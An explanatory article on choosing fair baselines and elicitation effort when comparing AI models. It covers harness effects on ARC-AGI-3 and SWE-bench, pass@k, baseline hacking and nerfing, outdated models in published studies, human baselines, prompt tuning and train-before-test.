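# Choosing fair baselines and elicitation effort when comparing AI models

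## What a comparison between models measures

Comparing AI models means giving two or more systems the same tasks and seeing how their scores differ. Developers publish such comparisons when they release a model, companies use them to decide which model to buy, and researchers use them to argue that a new training method works. Laboratories and governments also test models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers, and a score on these tests also means little without a baseline to compare it with. The baseline may be another model, an older method, a group of people or an existing tool such as a search engine. A baseline that is an AI model is called a comparison model.

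A model's score depends partly on how evaluators word the question, which tools they supply, how long the model may work and how many tries it gets. These choices are part of elicitation, which is whatever evaluators do after training to get a model to show an ability. A team may spend months on elicitation for one model and an afternoon on another, yet the two scores will look equally reliable in a table. *Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, warns that poor elicitation can make a model look less or more capable than it is. Default settings may hide an ability, while a setup fitted too closely to the test questions may produce a score that would not carry over to new ones.

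### Prompts, attempts and the software around a model

Language models start out as base models, which developers train only to continue text. A base model asked for the capital of Peru may well produce a second quiz question, since lists of quiz questions are common documents. To make an instruction-tuned model, the kind used in public chatbots, developers train a base model further on requests paired with good responses. The resulting model will usually just answer the question.

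A tester can also show a model what to do by putting solved examples in the prompt. Few-shot prompting puts several before the question, while zero-shot prompting gives only an instruction. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) measured the difference on GPT-3, a base model, without altering the model between conditions. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% right from an instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with as many examples as would fit (typically 10 to 100), a total gain of about seven points. The paper acknowledges that zero-shot tests are sometimes "unfairly hard", because even a person may not know what form the answer should take. GPT-3 is far behind current models, but a low zero-shot score can still reflect confusion about the format as well as ignorance of the answer.

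Many current tests concern agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. The harness, which some writers call a scaffold, is the software around the model. It provides the instructions and tools, and handles memory, retries and stopping rules. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the harness from the software that hands out tasks and grades results, and points out that testing an agent means testing the harness and the model together. Testers usually also set a token budget, which limits how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the model may read and write during one task. Many models also have a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much reasoning they write out before they act.

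The number of attempts matters too, because a model's output varies from run to run. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If a model solves a given task with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

When p is 0.5, the chance of solving a task is 50% with one attempt and about 94% with four. The formula holds for a single task but not for an average across tasks. OpenAI's launch post *GPT-6 Astra* gives results on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If every task had been equally hard for Sol, it would have solved about 96% within four attempts. The much smaller rise suggests that Sol fails some of the tasks nearly every time. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0%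 in one attempt and 99.2% within four, so it leads Sol by 32 points with one attempt each and by just over 30 with four each. Comparing Astra's four-attempt figure with Sol's single-attempt figure would give a misleading lead of 43 points.

### A score belongs to a model and its setup

The setup alone can nearly triple a model's score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% in the official harness on the public games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games that come without instructions. The poor result puzzled OpenAI's staff, who found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI reran the games with the reasoning kept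 and long histories summarised instead of cut, the same model scored 38.3% and wrote about a sixth as much text.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher number, but ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, then found a similar gap in its own tests of the next model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored at most 62.7% in the standard harness, which gives every model the same minimal interface, and 99.9% in a harness that uses OpenAI's own memory features. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra still scored 96.7% in the OpenAI-style harness, well above its score at maximum effort in the standard one. On these games, at least, memory handling affected scores more than the effort setting did.

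The pattern also appears in coding benchmarks. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined the public results for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. For models entered with two or more harnesses, the median gap between a model's best and worst scores was 15.6 percentage points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, entered with nine harnesses, solved between 168 and 317 problems depending on the harness, a range of 29.8 points. By comparison, the top thirty entries on the leaderboard span only 8.8 points.

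These are records of what various teams submitted between 2023 and 2025, and Liu and colleagues note that they do not isolate the effect of the software, since a stronger team may have worked harder. But that work is also elicitation effort, and on a leaderboard the model gets the credit for it. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a more controlled test on τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Switching only the harness changed one model's score by up to 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also changed the order of the models, with GPT-4o tying with Anthropic's Sonnet in one harness and coming last in another. The test used 15 tasks with one attempt at each, so 0.267 amounts to four tasks. This is thin evidence about the size of the effect, though its direction is consistent with the larger studies.

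### Splitting a reported lead

If setup can move a score this much, a reported lead is partly a fact about the models and partly a fact about how testers treated them. A little algebra separates the two. Fix a reference level of effort, say a named harness, one week of prompt work by a skilled engineer and a budget of a million tokens per task. Let c be the score a model would reach at that level, and let L be its shortfall, the number of points by which the actual test fell below c. The reported score is c − L. For models A and B, the reported difference is therefore

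(cA − LA) − (cB − LB) = (cA − cB) + (LB − LA)

The first bracket on the right is the lead at equal effort, and the second is the part of the lead that comes from unequal effort. Suppose A scores 70 and could reach 72, while B scores 55 and could reach 68. The reported lead is 15 points. At equal effort A would still lead, but only by 72 − 68 = 4 points. The other 11 points come from the difference between B's shortfall of 13 and A's shortfall of 2.

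When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, its results table listed 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 for Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a lead of 92.1 points. A footnote disclosed that Astra had used OpenAI's own harness, while Sol's figure came from the standard one. With the standard harness as the reference level, cA is 62.7 and cB is 7.8, so the lead at equal effort is still large, at 54.9 points. The remaining 37.2 points come from the harness. Astra's shortfall is negative here because its test went beyond the reference level. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* made the same correction and acknowledged that the outlet's own launch coverage had repeated the mismatched pair.

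The split changes if OpenAI's harness is the reference. Astra's c is 99.9 and its shortfall is zero, while Sol's 7.8% is too low by an unknown amount. Sol gained 25 points on the public games when OpenAI changed the settings. If it also gained 25 points on the semi-private games that ARC Prize uses for its official scores, the lead at equal effort would be about 67 points, but the size of that gain is only a guess.

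c is defined only relative to a reference level that somebody has chosen, so neither answer is the true one. ARC Prize uses its two harnesses to answer separate questions: how models compare through one shared interface, and how well a model does with the features its maker designed for it. ARC Prize and OpenAI defended different reference levels when OpenAI published its higher figures for Sol. ARC Prize replied, as The Decoder reported, that a standard setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. OpenAI thought tests should match the way people really use the models.

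A generous reference level can also hide a real difference between models, because no score goes above 100%. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100.00% on ARC-AGI-3, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Gaps that small, so close to the maximum score, are very weak evidence of how the three would rank on harder games.

No one can observe c directly either. Testers see scores only from the setups they tried, so the results cannot rule out a better prompt that nobody wrote. Trying more setups can show that a model reaches at least a certain score, allowing for luck and overfitting, but it cannot show that the search has found the best setup. Giving both models the same harness does not make their shortfalls equal. In the SWE-bench records, Liu and colleagues found pairs of harnesses in which one scored higher with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other scored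 higher with GPT-4o, with a swing of about 15 points in one case. No fixed correction for each harness would therefore put the models in their proper order. In practice, L is an estimate and should be reported with a range. Scores also vary by chance because each rests on a limited number of tasks and attempts.

### Two directions of error

In a product launch or a research paper, the comparison model's shortfall is usually the bigger concern. A developer who tunes the setup for A over many months, then runs B once with default settings, makes LB large and LA small, and the difference is added to the reported lead. This can happen without dishonesty, since people know their own system best and have every reason to keep improving its score. But the developer benefits from the mistake, while the makers of B, customers and other researchers are harmed. A customer may switch models for a 15-point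 gain and get 4, and a researcher may spend a year building on a method that adds little. The opposite error, a poor setup for the developer's own model, can lose the developer sales or a publication, so somebody will probably look for it.

In a test for dangerous abilities, by contrast, the harm comes from underestimating the model under test. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores 60 or more on a test of hacking skill. Model B from the example scores 55 and is released without them, although it could reach 68. The test gives false reassurance whenever the threshold lies above c − L but no higher than c. After release, an attacker with more patience than the tester can make up the shortfall and harm people who had no say in how thoroughly the model was tested. The developer, at least for a while, has saved the expense of both more thorough testing and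 the safeguards. Overestimating a model also does harm, through delayed releases and needless restrictions, but this mainly affects the developer and its customers.

Treating two models equally can keep the difference between their scores accurate even when both scores are too low. Suppose a tester under-elicits models A and B by 13 points each. The two shortfalls cancel in the comparison, so A's measured lead of 4 points is correct. But A scores 59 when it could score 72, and B scores 55 when it could score 68, so both fall below a threshold of 60 that they could exceed.

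## Choosing what to compare against

The algebra so far treated models A and B as given, but the right choice of B depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. Suppose a team trains an open model to summarise court rulings, and the training raises its score on a test from 58 to 70. The 12-point gain is evidence that the training helped, but not that the new model is the best one for the job, since a rival that the team never ran might score 85.

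*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a book-length guide, describes a baseline as "an experimental control". The control group in a drug trial shows whether patients would have recovered anyway, and a baseline should likewise rule out a way that the claim could be false. It therefore helps to write the claim down first and ask what result would disprove it. If a better prompt could have raised the untrained model to the trained model's score, the result doesn't show that the training was needed, so the comparison should include that prompt.

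| Claim | What to compare against | Usual wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| "This training method helps" | The starting model, and the cheapest other way to get the same gain | The starting model with a bare instruction, and nothing else |
| "This model is best" | The strongest rivals available on the test date | The developer's own previous model, or the rivals in last year's papers |
| "AI cannot do X" | The most capable models available on the test date | A free or cheap model that the researchers already had |
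| "AI is better than people at X" | A defined group of people, chosen for a stated reason | Whoever was easy to recruit |

### Methods, rivals and limits

Comparing a trained model only with its starting model rarely supports a claim about the training method, because almost any extra training on relevant examples can raise a score. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) recommend three comparisons for a new deep learning method. Removing its components one at a time (ablation) shows whether each one helps. Comparing it with a simple baseline shows whether a plainer kind of model does just as well, and comparing it with the best existing models of similar complexity shows whether it advances the field. Skipping the simple baseline is risky. When Ellington and colleagues had a language model write one for each of 36 published scientific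 tasks, the baseline matched or beat the published method on 12.

The simplest baseline is sometimes to do nothing. For methods that select the most useful input variables before training, *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (2026) recommends always including a run that keeps every variable. *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025), guidelines from a network of researchers who study how to choose and configure algorithms, recommends including a simple, well-known approach alongside competitive ones, and adds that random guessing is often a relevant baseline and takes very little compute. For a language model, the simple baseline will usually be a prompt with solved examples or the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning.

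To claim that a model is best, an evaluator needs to compare it with the strongest rivals, but can easily choose weaker ones. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) points out that researchers typically cherry-pick the competitors unless a field has an obvious champion. They may also cherry-pick the benchmarks. The feature-selection study found that new methods beat their competitors between 33.3% and 100% of the time, depending on the paper, and that papers with fewer datasets and competitors generally reported higher win rates. This doesn't prove that anyone picked rivals in order to win, because a method is also more likely to win every comparison by luck when there are few of them. Either way, a win over two rivals on three datasets deserves little weight.

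A claim that a model is the strongest also needs a date. The ACL, the main scholarly association for language technology, treats work that appeared less than three months before a submission deadline as contemporaneous, so authors need not run detailed comparisons with it. That is a reasonable limit on what reviewers can demand of a small team, but a paper that omits a ten-week-old model can claim only that its own model led the field on some earlier date. Many good papers don't need such a claim, and ACL Rolling Review, the association's shared peer-review system, tells reviewers that failing to beat the state of the art is not a weakness unless the authors said they had beaten it.

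Claims that AI cannot do something are the hardest to support, because a single success refutes them. If an old, cheap model passes a test, that is enough to show that AI can pass it, but a failure by the same model is very weak evidence about stronger ones. A researcher with access only to a free chatbot therefore can't show that a task is beyond AI.

### Choosing weak rivals and holding rivals back

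Critics of machine-learning research have names for three ways a comparison can favour the researchers' own model. Baseline hacking means choosing weak models to compare against. Baseline nerfing means putting less work into training the other models, for instance by leaving their learning rates at the default after carefully tuning one's own. Runtime nerfing means putting less work into the settings used when the other models answer questions, such as the sampling temperature or the token budget.

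In the earlier algebra, baseline hacking means choosing a rival with a low capability c, while nerfing means taking a rival with a decent c and giving it a large shortfall L. A developer who wants to avoid a rival capable of scoring 68 can replace it with one that scores 55 at best, or run it badly enough that it scores 55, and the reported lead is the same. A reader who knows the field may notice that the stronger rival is missing, but can detect the bad run only from a record of how the developer tuned each system.

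The critics who coined these terms treat baseline hacking as deliberate, but think both kinds of nerfing can plausibly happen by accident. That seems right about nerfing, since people know their own system best. The choice of baselines is less clear-cut, because researchers may not know about the right one. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), a study of papers written by AI agents, describes one on data cleaning that neither cited nor compared against ShapleyPipe, an existing method that closely resembled its own. Many of the agents' papers compared mainly with older or easier methods. An accidental omission inflates a lead as much as a deliberate one, and the term "weak baseline" covers both without assuming a motive.

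In at least one field, papers often report weak scores for familiar baselines. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) gathered published results for models that learn from networks of linked items. In 67.1% of the papers analysed, at least one baseline scored significantly worse than another paper had already reported for the same method. A paper with many baselines is more likely to include a weak one, so the share of individual results that were significantly worse is more informative. That share reached 29.6% on the worst dataset. Some of these gaps may be due to chance, because the best of many published scores is likely to be a lucky one. But looking up a baseline's best published score takes minutes, and an evaluator whose own run falls well short of it should find out why before reporting the lower score.

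A baseline can also be too strong. If a team claims to have the best translation model for phones, the fair comparison is with other models that fit on a phone. Losing to a model that needs a data centre would be little evidence against that claim.

### How far published tests lag behind the frontier

Researchers who write about what "AI" can do have often tested systems much weaker than the best available. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, tried to measure the gap. They searched OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly work, for papers published between January 2022 and April 2026, and used a language model to sort the 112,303 results. They kept 18,574 papers that tested a named language model on an applied task, such as diagnosis or legal reasoning, and reported a numerical result.

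To score distance, Gringras and Salahshoor used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sits at 130 on it and GPT-5 at 150. For each paper they calculated

gap = index of the best model publicly available on the test date − index of the best model that the paper tested

In their September 2026 revision, they could do this for 12,668 papers. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. About one in six papers had tested the best model then available. The gap grew by an average of 4.07 points per year of publication, but not steadily. The median was 12.63 points for papers from 2023, 2.21 for 2024 and 14.01 from 2025 onwards.

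Old models account for only part of this. In 4,014 papers, the developer had already released a more capable model within 90 days of the tested one. For example, a paper might test GPT-4o mini when GPT-4o was available. In most of these cases, the tested model was GPT-3.5 Turbo and the more capable one was GPT-4.

Testing a modest model is harmless if the conclusion is about that model. But Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about AI or language models as a class, and that the odds of such wording rose by about 23% a year. Readers often can't tell what a result applies to, because only 18.4% of the 4,757 papers whose full text the software could process stated when the tests took place. The pair's proposed reporting checklist, VERSIO-AI, is meant to correct this omission.

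The missing dates also weaken the audit. Where a paper gave no date, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing happened 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. The 746 papers with a stated date and a usable score show a median gap of only 3.52 points. This may be because real delays are longer than 180 days, so the audit compared many papers with frontier models released after their tests ran. Assuming a one-year delay lowers the median for the whole sample to 3.83, while assuming no delay raises it to 14.84. Alternatively, authors who record a date may also tend to choose newer models. The dated papers are not a random sample, since 28% of medical papers gave a date and only 5% of coding papers did.

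The audit also treats papers that say only "ChatGPT" as tests of GPT-3.5 Turbo. If they all used the best model that ChatGPT offered at the time, on any subscription, the overall median drops to 2.21. Gringras and Salahshoor checked 189 of these papers whose full text did name the model, and found that their assumption had overstated the gap in 119 and understated it in none. Correcting those 189 left the overall median unchanged, but they are a small part of the sample. The median is also higher for journal articles (12.63) than for arXiv preprints (2.91).

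The median gap stayed above zero under every assumption, but Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that this was nearly guaranteed, because a paper can hardly test a model better than the best one available. Only the size of the gap is informative, and it is much less certain than the audit's narrow error range of 10.31 to 10.45 suggests. A typical journal article probably trails the frontier by a good deal, but the evidence that preprints do is weaker.

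A large gap also does not show that a finding is wrong. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the studies on newer models, and newer models will still fail some of the tasks that older ones failed. If outdated models were producing many false "AI cannot" results, papers with negative conclusions might lag further behind than papers with positive ones. Gringras and Salahshoor checked and found that they did not (the difference was −0.29 points, with a 95% interval from −0.79 to 0.20). A negative result from an old model does not settle whether current models would fail too, so the test has to be rerun on them.

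*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026), a separate audit of medicine, also found a growing lag, using release dates instead of an index. It measured the time from the release of the newest model named in a study to the study's publication. The average rose from 1.33 quarters in early 2023 to 6.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Randomised trials, the most rigorous studies, used models 4.6 quarters older than comparable work did.

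Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the lag in randomised trials to the choice of model rather than to slow research. They found that 62% of the trials had tested a discontinued model family, and that among studies of families still under development, trials lagged no more than other work. This argument has two weaknesses. The comparison includes only 22 trials of current families, and slow research could itself produce the 62%, because a model that was current when a trial enrolled its first patient may be discontinued by the time the results appear. Their practical advice is more convincing: trial designers can commit to the newest model available at registration, or plan from the start to swap models during the study.

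### Which people, with which tools

Comparisons with people have similar problems and are often described less well. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, drew up a checklist from measurement theory and used it to review 115 human baselines in AI evaluations. They found that the methods were generally not rigorous enough to measure the difference between people and models reliably, and that the write-ups generally left out too much for readers to judge the comparison. Claims of "super-human" performance often rest on baselines like these.

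"People" might mean the public, working professionals or the best specialist in the world, and the choice can reverse a result. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working with the same instructions and tools as the AI. That suits its purpose of comparing AI systems with the general range of human ability. The same sample would be a poor baseline for the claim that a model reads X-rays better than radiologists.

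*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well models design machine-learning experiments, so its human baseline required specialists. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 people with relevant research experience, many from well-known laboratories, and paid each of them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. At least two people attempted each of the eight tasks, with the same computing budget as the models and the same AI assistant to write the code. Participants could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best attempt on each task became the baseline. This baseline needed 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same scores (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

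Comparing the model's average over six runs per task with the best human attempt makes the test harder for the model, so it is a cautious way to test whether a model beats experts. But each task had an average of three experts, and the best of them may be much weaker than the best in the field. The result supports the claim that the model did better than a few well-prepared specialists who each had about a week.

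Whether the people in a human baseline may use AI should also depend on the claim. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of how well an AI agent can build other AI agents, two people attempted each task with a four-hour guideline and could use Claude Code, a programming assistant. The agent under test did worse than the better human attempt on most tasks. This comparison is useful to an employer whose engineers already use such assistants and who is deciding whether to let an agent work alone. It does not show how the agent compares with unaided engineers, who would presumably have done worse than those with the assistant.

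People, like badly prompted models, can also perform below their ability. If volunteers are bored, unmotivated or unfamiliar with the interface, a model compared with them looks better than it should. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities, therefore asks for details that many write-ups omit: how many people took part, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them and what resources they had. Testers with no human baseline should explain why and offer another reference point, such as expert judgment. Uplift studies instead need a control group of people who have only existing tools.

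### A worked example

Suppose a hospital team fine-tunes an open model to spot dangerous drug combinations in patient notes, and wants to announce that it is "the best AI model for the job". To support that claim, the team needs to compare its model against the strongest rivals, open and closed. It also wants to credit its training method for the model's performance, so it adds the starting model, with and without solved examples in the prompt. It also includes the rule-based checker that the hospital already uses. The team has 2,000 test notes, but the best closed model costs $2 per note and the budget for running it is $500, so the team tests that model on a random 250 notes.

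| System | Notes tested | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 2,000 | 81% |
| Starting model, instruction only | 2,000 | 66% |
| Starting model, solved examples | 2,000 | 74% |
| Hospital's existing checker | 2,000 | 70% |
| Best open rival | 2,000 | 78% |
| Best closed rival | 250 | 83% |
| Fine-tuned model, same 250 notes | 250 | 80% |

The training method gets credit for 7 points, the gain over solved examples, and not for the 15 points that a bare instruction would suggest. For the comparison with rivals, the team needs to know how far chance could have moved the result. When two models answer the same n notes, and exactly one of them is right on a share d of those notes, the standard error of a lead Δ is

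√((d − Δ²) / n)

With d at 0.20 and a lead of 3 points, the 95% margin is about 2 points either way on 2,000 notes and 5.5 points on 250. The fine-tuned model therefore beats the open rival by between 1 and 5 points, while the closed rival could be anywhere from 2.5 points worse than the fine-tuned model to 8.5 points better. The team cannot call its model the best. The small sample was still worth buying, because without it the table would have shown the fine-tuned model in first place.

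If privacy rules forbid sending any patient notes to an outside company, the team could write artificial notes and run every model on those. This would give some idea of the closed model's strength, though artificial notes may be easier than real ones. The team could also leave the closed model out, which some researchers would defend on principle. In *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines*, the programmer and blogger Willison quotes a rule from the researcher Anna Rogers that nobody should have to compare against a model that is not open and reasonably reproducible. ACL Rolling Review has a narrower rule, which lets reviewers ask for a closed model only if the comparison bears directly on the paper's claim.

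The narrower claim is better. The hospital team can show that its training method works without testing a closed model, but "the best AI model for the job" is a claim about closed models too, and the team's lack of access to them doesn't make them weaker. The team can instead say that, as of the test date, its model beat the best open model that the hospital could run on its own computers. That is also more useful to a hospital that cannot send its notes anywhere else. The team should not test the closed developer's cheapest model as a stand-in for its best one and keep the word "best".

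## Deciding what equal treatment means

Once the hospital team has chosen which models to compare against, it must decide how to run them. It could give every model the same prompt, spend the same effort on finding a good prompt for each one, or train them all on the same patient notes before the test. All three count as equal treatment, but they can rank different models first because each sets a different reference level for the capability c in the earlier algebra.

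| Standard | What evaluators hold equal | Claim it supports | Models it tends to favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared setup | Prompt and settings | "With this prompt, A does better than B" | Models whose training resembles the prompt's format |
| Equal search | Effort spent looking for each model's best setup | "A team that tunes its prompts will get more from A" | Models that improve a lot when the prompt changes |
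| Equal fine-tuning | Extra training on the task | "A is the better model to adapt to this task" | Models with little earlier practice on such tasks |

### Generating answers and scoring them

Whichever standard evaluators choose, they should mark every model's answers in the same way. The best-practice document that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published in July 2026 separates scoring answers from generating them. Scoring, which covers the criteria, rubric and grader, should always be comparable. Generation, which covers the prompt format and the model's settings, may vary with the purpose. Evaluators who want to know whether a particular prompt works better with one model than another should hold the prompt constant. If they want to know what each model is capable of, a prompt that suits one of them badly is of little use.

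The difference arises because a new prompt changes what the model produces, while a new grader changes only the score. If a lenient grader marks model A's essays and a strict one marks model B's, A can score higher even when the essays are identical.

Answer formats fall between the two. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) asked models to solve chess puzzles and return each move in a fixed, machine-readable format. For every model, a good move in the wrong format counted as a failure. Illegal moves made up 9.0% of the answers from Meta's Muse Spark, compared with 0.5% from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The prompt listed every legal move, so Lesort and colleagues suspect that formatting was partly to blame. An evaluator who cares about chess but not formatting should make the instructions clearer and keep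 the scoring rule the same.

### One prompt for all, or the best prompt for each

A shared setup takes little effort to run, is easy to repeat, and prevents testers from working harder on one model than another. It also suits a comparison for people who will type plain requests and accept the response they get. But someone has to choose the prompt, and that choice can determine how the models rank.

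In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) ran six models on seven benchmarks from HELM, a widely used test suite, and kept HELM's scoring throughout. With HELM's usual prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 84.0% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and GPT-4o scored 81.1%. With the best of five prompting methods for each model, GPT-4o led by 90.7% to 84.2%. On 1,000 questions, chance could explain Gemini's 2.9-point lead but not GPT-4o's 6.5-point lead. Rankings shifted on five of the seven benchmarks.

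Tuning the prompt to each model had little to do with this result. When the shared prompt simply asked for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o scored 90.7% and Gemini scored 83.1%. Two shared prompts therefore ranked these models in opposite orders. Across all models and benchmarks, asking for reasoning raised the average score from 61.4% to 66.2%, and automated searches for better prompts raised it only to 66.3%.

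Identical settings can also produce very different amounts of output. In the chess test, Lesort and colleagues set reasoning effort to "low" for three of the models. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite then wrote about 14 tokens per move, Luna about 1,500 and Muse Spark about 8,200.

A company building a product will normally adjust the prompt to whichever model it uses, so it has more use for a comparison of tuned models. Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, tested how much this matters on five models from 2024 and eight datasets, five of them internal to the software company SAP. They ranked the models with a standard prompt, used an automatic method to improve the instructions for each model, and ranked them again. To compare the rankings they used Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of models:

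τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Identical rankings score 1, fully reversed rankings score −1, and rankings in which half the pairs have swapped score 0. The average was 0.23, so about 62% of pairs kept their order. On GSM8K, first place went from a closed model to an open one with 8 billion parameters. Five models make only ten pairs per dataset, and Sadjoli and colleagues did not repeat the tuning to see how much the results varied, so some of the swaps were probably between models that were nearly tied. Even so, a buyer would often have chosen a different model with the standard prompt than with tuned prompts.

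Searching equally hard with each model requires choosing a unit of effort, such as trials or dollars. At the prices in the chess study, a thousand calls cost $0.17 for Flash Lite and $1.92 for Luna, so a budget of $100 per model buys about eleven times as many trials of Flash Lite as of Luna. A dollar budget makes sense for a buyer with limited money. For a researcher who wants to know how well each model can perform, it makes sense to give each one the same number of trials, such as 500.

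Searching for one model's best prompt while its rivals keep their default prompts would be runtime nerfing. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) simulated this on a leaderboard for embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for use in search. The better prompt alone changed the favoured model's rank.

### Practice that looks like ability

Even a perfect search for prompts leaves models unequal, because some have had far more practice at the kind of task in the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) named this problem in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, which first circulated in 2024. Training on the test task means using any knowledge about tests during training, such as by adding question-and-answer examples to the pretraining text or choosing the mix of text that produces the best benchmark scores. It differs from training on the test data,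 where a model has already seen the questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues treat training on the test task as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. But a model with plenty of practice at multiple-choice questions will do better on multiple-choice tests of law, biology and history alike, and so appear to know more.

To measure the effect, they tested 56 base models on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers many subjects. For each benchmark they fitted the equation

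accuracy = r + α · max(0, log F − e) + θN + error

Here r is the score from random guessing, F is the model's training compute, and e is the point at which models start to beat guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal training compute. This lead was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same material, roughly 100,000 multiple-choice examples for MMLU and 600,000 maths examples for GSM8K. The lead fell to half a point on each benchmark, a difference that was not statistically significant.

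They also produced the same kind of lead on purpose by fine-tuning copies of the older models on the practice material and comparing them with the originals. The copies led by about 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, and the lead disappeared once both groups received further training.

The most telling experiment changed only the format of the questions. Two other benchmarks, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, normally don't list the options in the prompt, and the option the model assigns the highest probability counts as its answer. In that format, the newer models had no significant lead. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed the options and asked the models to pick one, the newer models led by 12 points on ARC-Challenge and 11 on HellaSwag. When they made the opposite change to MMLU, the newer models' lead shrank from 7 points to less than one. Most of that lead came from skill at multiple-choice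 questions.

The extra training also changed comparisons between model families. Before it, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 looked clearly better than Llama 2 and Pythia, and the Pythia models did no better than guessing. Afterwards, all three families performed about equally for the same training compute.

### Train-before-Test

If uneven practice distorts rankings, it should also make benchmarks disagree, because each model will have had more practice for some tests than for others. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, ICLR 2026) tested whether benchmarks agree more when models receive equal fine-tuning. The study used 61 open base and instruction-tuned models from six families, none with more than 14 billion parameters. Its 24 benchmarks covered language understanding, common sense, question answering, science, maths and medicine.

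For each model and benchmark, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on up to 50,000 of the benchmark's own training examples, going through them five times. They used parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They tried three learning rates, kept the version that did best on separate validation examples, and ran it on the test questions with no solved examples in the prompt. This produced 61 × 24 = 1,464 fine-tuned models. Where training didn't improve the score, they reported the original one. For instruction-tuned models, they also tried the questions with and without chat formatting and kept the better result, so the method also includes a small amount of equal search.

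Fine-tuning raised the average τ between the rankings from two benchmarks from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks put a given pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time before fine-tuning and 88% after. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The biggest outlier, a test of factual questions called NQ-Open, went from an average τ of 0.23 with the other benchmarks to 0.74. Even the two maths benchmarks agreed only modestly before fine-tuning, with a τ of 0.55, which rose to 0.84.

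Zhang and colleagues then put all the scores into one matrix, with the models along one side and the benchmarks along the other. If a single factor explained everything, each score would follow the pattern

score of model m on benchmark b ≈ average score on b + (strength of m) × (weight of b)

Principal component analysis, a statistical method, measures how much of the variation one such factor can explain. The share was 70% without fine-tuning and 86% with it. Among the Qwen models alone, it rose from 74% to 93%, and the paper calls the resulting matrix "essentially rank one". The factor also rises with pretraining compute. Much of what looks like specialisation, with one model good at medicine and another at common sense, may therefore come from differences in how much the models were trained for those tasks.

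Agreement alone doesn't show that the new rankings are right, since the same training might have erased real differences between models. The best evidence against this comes from a measure taken before any fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues collected text written in 2025, after the models' release, and measured how well each model predicted it. Ranking the models this way agreed with the rankings after fine-tuning, with an average τ of 0.78 for base models but only 0.51 for instruction-tuned models. The lower value is unsurprising because instruction tuning tends to make models worse at predicting ordinary text.

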